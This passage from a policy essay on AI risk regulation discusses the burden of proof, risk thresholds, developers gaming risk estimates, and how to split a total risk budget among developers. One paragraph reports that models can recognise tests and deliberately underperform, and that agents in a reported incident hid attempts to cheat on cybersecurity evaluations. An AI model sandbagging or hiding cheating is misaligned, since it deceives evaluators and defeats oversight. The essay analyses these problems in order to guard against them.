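There are good reasons to follow the older industries and put the burden on the developer. Developers know their systems best and profit from releasing them. If the burden lay with the regulator, a developer would also gain by skipping a test, because missing evidence would count in its favour. Under the model clause, missing evidence widens the assessor's distribution, which raises the mean and makes the system less likely to pass.

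The burden of proof in climate policy has been less demanding. Nobody has to show that a new power station is safe for the climate before it opens, and emissions continued while governments argued about the evidence. That history is a reason to settle the burden of proof for AI systems before they are in use.

The objection is that developers may be unable to prove that a technology without a long record is safe, even if it is. People would then lose its benefits. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness. A well-drafted law would not cover a narrow medical tool like this one, but general-purpose systems have valuable uses too.

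A burden of proof that rises with the risk would reduce this cost. Koessler and colleagues describe a British approach with two thresholds. Risk above the higher threshold is unacceptable. A company may proceed with a risk between the two if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means that further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI regulator could require the full 95 percent demonstration only for systems that might plausibly cause a catastrophe, and a much simpler one for the rest. But developers would then have a reason to make their systems look less capable than they are, because their own tests would determine which systems face the stricter requirement.

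### Gaming the estimate

A developer with billions at stake will look for the cheapest way to pass, whether that is making the system safer or changing the risk estimate. In the example, the developer could keep the median at 1 in 50,000 and reach 95 percent confidence by arguing that the 95th percentile is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The mean would then be about 1 in 31,000, so the unchanged system would pass both conditions in the clause.

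The chance that the model is wrong is even easier to adjust, because it can't be read from any data set. Zamalloa-Chion fears "clever arguments from AI labs" for risks as low as 1 in 10 billion, and regulation that rewards such arguments. A calculation may well give a number that low, but only someone almost certain that the calculation is right should believe it. If the calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the mean risk is at least 1 in 100,000.

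The regulator could therefore set a minimum probability that assessors must give to their model being wrong, and let them go below it only if their past forecasts were well calibrated. Nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 years, but the regulator can score forecasts of smaller things, such as how many of a system's safeguards outside testers will break in a month. If assessors' 90 percent ranges contain the result only 60 percent of the time, the regulator should widen all their distributions, including those for catastrophes.

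Developers could also influence the evidence before it reaches the assessor. They could train a model on questions that resemble the official tests, run many tests and report only the best results, or release a system just before an estimate expires. Keeping test questions private and giving the assessor full access to internal records would make this harder. The assessor should also choose when to test.

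Unlike CO2, AI systems may themselves distort the evidence by behaving differently when someone measures them. The UN panel warns that models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform in them. In the Hugging Face incident, according to dpa-AFX, agents concealed their attempts to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. Assessors therefore have to allow for the possibility that a system with a good result was hiding what it could do, which widens the distribution just as the system becomes more capable.

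### Dividing the limit among developers

The model clause limits total risk, so someone has to divide that total. The Delegation Risk Framework proposes budgets for the risk that organisations run when they delegate tasks to AI systems. Its page *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* borrows ways of sharing a carbon budget, such as allocation by past emissions or in equal shares. It also borrows tradable permits, independent verification and limits that tighten over time.

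The page leaves out the probability that the IPCC attaches to its carbon budget. It gives the remaining budget for 1.5°C as about 400 gigatonnes from 2023, without stating a chance of success, whereas the IPCC's 400 gigatonnes counted from 2020 and gave a 67 percent chance. For AI, the page suggests that an organisation cap its total risk at a dollar amount per month, reduce the cap by 10 percent a year and use conservative estimates where it is uncertain. The page does not say how confident the organisation must be that its risk is under the cap.

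Some ideas borrowed from carbon budgets also fit AI risk badly. Trading works for CO2 because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. If a developer with a secure internal model sold its allowance to one that releases its models openly, the recorded total would stay the same, but the estimate behind the second developer's share might be far less certain. One proposed allocation, modelled on the idea that rich countries should cut emissions first, would give larger shares to early-stage projects and smaller ones to developers with advanced safety teams. This would allow the most risk to those least able to control it. The page acknowledges that AI risk is harder to measure than CO2 and that it is often unclear who is responsible for it.

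Another reason to use the mean is that a limit on mean risk can be divided among developers. If ten developers each have a mean risk of 1 in 100,000, the total mean risk is at most 1 in 10,000. Confidence levels don't add up this way. If each developer is 95 percent sure to be within its share, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are is only about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰).
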